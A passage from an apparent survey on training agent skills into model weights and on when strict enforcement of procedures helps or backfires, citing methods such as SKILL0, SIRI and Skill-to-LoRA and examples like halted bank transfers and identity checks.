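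Other researchers train particular procedures into the model so that it no longer needs the text. One reason is that agents may rarely use the text they have. *SkillCore* (2026) found that agents successfully loaded a skill and then took further actions in only 3.2% of the runs collected for the study.

There are several ways to do this kind of training:

- *SKILL0* (2026) starts with the full skill text in the context and gradually withdraws it as the model learns to work without it.
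- *SKILLC* (2026) runs the same tasks with and without the skill during training, and uses the difference to reward success without it.
- *SIRI* (2026) has the model imitate actions from runs in which a skill improved the result, then discards the skills.
- *Skill-to-LoRA* (2026) trains a small separate set of weights for each skill, which the system loads in place of the skill's text.

These methods turn a written procedure into internal knowledge, so the model no longer has to choose between the two. But if the company later changes the procedure, the old version stays in the model's internal knowledge and conflicts with the new text. Skill-to-LoRA should make updates easier, since developers can replace one skill's weights without retraining the whole model.

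Selecting skills by their results also works better for advice than for binding rules. SIRI copies only what improves the outcome, and a required identity check may never improve it. The training reward would have to include compliance as well as success to preserve the check.

### When strict enforcement backfires

The more firmly a system enforces a procedure, the more the result depends on the person who wrote it. For example, SOP-Agent's filter would enforce the wrong command in the cooling branch. A high compliance score wouldn't reveal the error, because the agent would be following the procedure exactly.

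A plan can also look sound but turn out to be incomplete. In two of MarkovSim's runs, the agent carried out an approved step faithfully, but a later step needed a detail the plan had left out. The agent could fix both faults only because the harness let it change finished work.

Fixed routes have a similar drawback in customer service. Yu and colleagues chose not to block departures from the route because customers change their minds and information can arrive in several valid orders. Strands Agents also warns that fixed graphs limit an agent's ability to adapt and take a lot of work to maintain when requirements change.

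If the agent could win the lamp game by carrying the lamp to the clock, the rule that stops it from picking up the lamp would block a valid solution.

Stopping the agent can do damage. If a check halts a bank transfer after the money has left one account but before it reaches the other, the customer is worse off than if the check had only raised a warning. Elkoussy and Perez point out that the right response depends on the task, and might be to block the action, warn the agent, undo earlier steps or call a person.

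Firm checks make most sense for mandatory steps and irreversible actions, and they should run before the first such action. For example, a phone company can lock an account until the caller passes the identity check, but let the agent decide how to explain an outage.
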